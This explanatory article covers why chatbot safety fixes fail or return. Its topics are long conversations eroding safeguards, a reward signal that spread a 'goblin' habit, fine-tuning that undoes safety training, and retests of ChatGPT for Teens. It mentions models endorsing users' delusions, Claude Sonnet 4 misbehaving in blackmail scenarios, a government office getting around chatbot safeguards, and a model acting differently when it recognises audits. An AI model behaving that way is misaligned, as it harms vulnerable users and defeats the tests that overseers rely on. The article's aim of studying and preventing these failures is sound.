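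In November, two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over the images. The central allegation, reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), is that Grok had a mode designed to produce nudity. If this is true, xAI was trying to restrict something it had designed Grok to do, and filtering particular requests would not have removed the cause.

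### Why long conversations weaken safeguards

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of decline using the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long. For each user message, they gave a model the original chat up to and including that message, then had GPT-5.1 check the model's reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The chat history always contained the original chatbot's replies, not those of the model being tested.

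In a separate experiment, the researchers also gave the model earlier parts of the same conversation. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and adding 350 messages raised that rate to 41.1%. A company that tested the model with only the last few messages would have underestimated how often it failed.

Repaired failures return partly because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, but that can't be the whole reason. When Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly in the conversation, the conversation's length still had an effect. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of replies that discouraged harm by about the same amount, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

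Gaps in training are another likely reason. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in their scenarios mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the scenarios involved using software tools. Without relevant training, it reproduced patterns learned from general text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Training mostly on short chats could leave a similar gap for conversations of several hundred messages. A very long chat may also exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. The software then has to drop or shorten the earliest messages, which may contain the first warning signs.

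Long chats are also hard to grade. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that a user may be becoming psychotic even if each of the chatbot's replies looks harmless, so a grader needs to see how the user has changed as well as the latest reply.

### Carrying warning signs forward

In May 2026 OpenAI described repairs for two versions of this problem. It trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of what the user had said earlier in a long chat. To carry context between separate chats, it introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. The system keeps each note for a limited time and gives it to ChatGPT in a later chat only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

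Suppose a user says on Monday that he wants to hurt his neighbour, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask how to find out someone's work schedule. The second question would look ordinary on its own, but the note about Monday's chat gives ChatGPT a reason to refuse and try to calm him down.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult:

| Test | Improvement in safe replies, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe replies, harm to others |
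|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell from the table how many unsafe replies remain. It also ran more than 4,000 evaluations of the notes, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as a risk when they have said nothing alarming, and that person might not know why.

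Safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and violence towards others. The man who hears messages in radio playlists is excited and threatens nobody, so his conversations would probably not produce a summary. A new chat could then begin with no record of how far his belief had developed.

### Where the goblins came from

A repair can also fail because the company has treated a symptom without finding the cause. The clearest public example is harmless. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began looking into the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors and asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

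The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On those figures, goblins came up about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

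The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit kept growing. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's programming tool, to compare replies written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies with creatures. The signal was meant to encourage a playful style, and creatures apparently counted as playful.

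The reward didn't fully explain the goblins in ordinary chats, because OpenAI had applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The company tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, which showed that the habit had spread beyond the setting where the model learned it. OpenAI had then reused some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made later models more likely to repeat the habit. In GPT-5.5's training examples, staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

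OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, OpenAI suppressed the habit with an instruction in the prompt. It also published a command that removed the instruction for users who wanted the creature references, which shows that the habit was still in the weights.

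The same thing could happen with a harmful habit. If a company rewarded warmth in one optional personality, and warm replies tended to agree with users, the habit of agreeing could spread to replies to all users and persist after the company removed that personality. This habit would be harder to trace than the goblins, which staff can count with a word search. No single word marks a reply that agrees with a delusion, so staff would need a classifier or human readers to find the pattern. OpenAI took months to trace the goblins, even though the word was easy to count.

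### When later training undoes a repair

Companies keep training their models after a repair, for example to make them better at programming or more pleasant to talk to. This training can weaken what a model learned about safety, even when the training examples are harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations that researchers have proposed. Safety training may mainly change the first few words of a reply, so a model that gets past those words continues as if it had never had the training. The effects of safety training may also depend on a small share of the model's weights. Or a model may quickly return to its earlier habits because it learned them from far more text than it saw in safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes another line of research, on harmless examples that push safety-related weights in the wrong direction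 while teaching the model something useful.

Training a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests can also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found this under some conditions when they trained three small open models to answer harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse. The training data contained no harmful requests, so the models had apparently learned to refuse less in general. Ordinary harmless data had a smaller effect. The researchers built their examples to study this danger, so the result doesn't show that a normal update would do as much damage. Still, a company should rerun its tests of harmful requests whenever it repairs over-refusal.

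Later training doesn't always erase a repair. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning and that the model's behaviour kept improving during it. The improvements may have been more durable because the researchers had changed the model's broader expectations about how an AI behaves, as well as its answers to particular prompts.

Scores for deployed models also rise and fall from one model to the next, as they did on OpenAI's mental health tests. On the real conversations in *DelusionEval*, GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, the newer GPT-4o about 50%, and the still newer GPT-5.4 15.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.0% for behaviours such as expressing romantic affection, compared with 13.6% for the smaller, older Haiku 4.5. Outsiders can't tell from these scores which part of training caused the differences, but a company can't assume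 that a newer or larger model has kept every repair.

### Retesting ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with a promise of stronger protections. Common Sense Media's research arm had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, so it ran the same prompts again after the launch. Across both rounds it used more than 4,000. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives these results for accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

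| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline referrals is probably too large to be chance, but the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be. The change in referrals also varied widely by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The institute's clinicians judged much of the advice sound, but ChatGPT had almost stopped asking questions that could reveal how much danger a teenager was in. Nearly all its replies to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, and only 13% did afterwards.

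The institute can't tell whether the teen mode caused these changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI disputes the overall findings, saying that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both could be right, since the institute used a fixed set of prompts while OpenAI was describing what real teenagers saw. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the share of relevant conversations in which a hotline appeared.

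In a separate test of the parental alerts, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played teenagers who explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI responded that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it added this to its help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, but it doesn't say how many.

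Accounts that the institute had used for weeks did better, producing four alerts. Two arrived before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two arrived after the launch, both within an hour of testing on those topics. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of any one message. That would reduce false alarms, but it could also mean that parents hear nothing the first time their child mentions suicide. The evidence is thin, because there were only four alerts and the linking delay could explain some of the missing ones.

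Another test may have ended too soon to trigger ChatGPT's teen protections, because it lasted seven days and OpenAI says that its age prediction can take up to two weeks. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and sometimes said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies but never switched on the protections.

Retests by outsiders have exposed weaknesses at other companies too. In May 2026, the US Government Accountability Office got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within 12 hours, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). The companies say they have since strengthened those safeguards.

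### Keeping old failures as tests

A company can catch many returning faults by keeping earlier failures as regression tests. For the radio case, engineers would save the full chat and its settings, with a description of an acceptable reply. They would also add variants with other delusions and versions that start at different points in the conversation, because a pass on the original chat alone would show only that the narrow fix still works.

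They also need to run each test many times. If the chatbot still agrees with the man in 5% of attempts, a single run will miss the fault 95% of the time. Sixty runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A company testing a repaired model should also run the old model on the same conversations and compare the two. In *DelusionEval*, 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies in the relevant conversations were delusional. When Moore and colleagues gave those conversations to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the rate was only 50.3%. They expected a drop because they had picked conversations that went badly, and a new attempt often goes better by chance. A company that compared its repaired model only with the saved replies would wrongly attribute this chance improvement to the repair.

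Regression tests cover only failures that the company knows about. Tests built from production traffic, such as OpenAI's replay of real conversations to a candidate model, can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for, and fresh samples reflect what people are currently asking. But rare failures may not appear in the sample, so the company needs both kinds of test.

Regression tests and replayed production conversations both become less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. Regression tests are especially vulnerable because they stay the same for years, and a model may have seen them, or articles about them, in its training data. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so those models couldn't have learned about them. Moore and colleagues have published their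 shorter conversations, so any company can use them, but future models may also learn from them. Production conversations are more recent and look more natural, but a model could still recognize a replay from an old date or another model's writing style.

A model's measured failure rate can fall just because the model has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and fails 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 40% of tests, its measured failure rate is 6%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%. The company might then announce that failures had dropped by two-thirds, although users would still encounter them 10% of the time.

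Claude Mythos 5.2 often seemed to recognise Anthropic's audits as tests and act differently, so the problem appears to be real. A company can check for it by comparing test results with the rate of failures in real conversations after release. If the test score improves but the failure rate in those conversations doesn't fall, the model may have learned to recognise the test.
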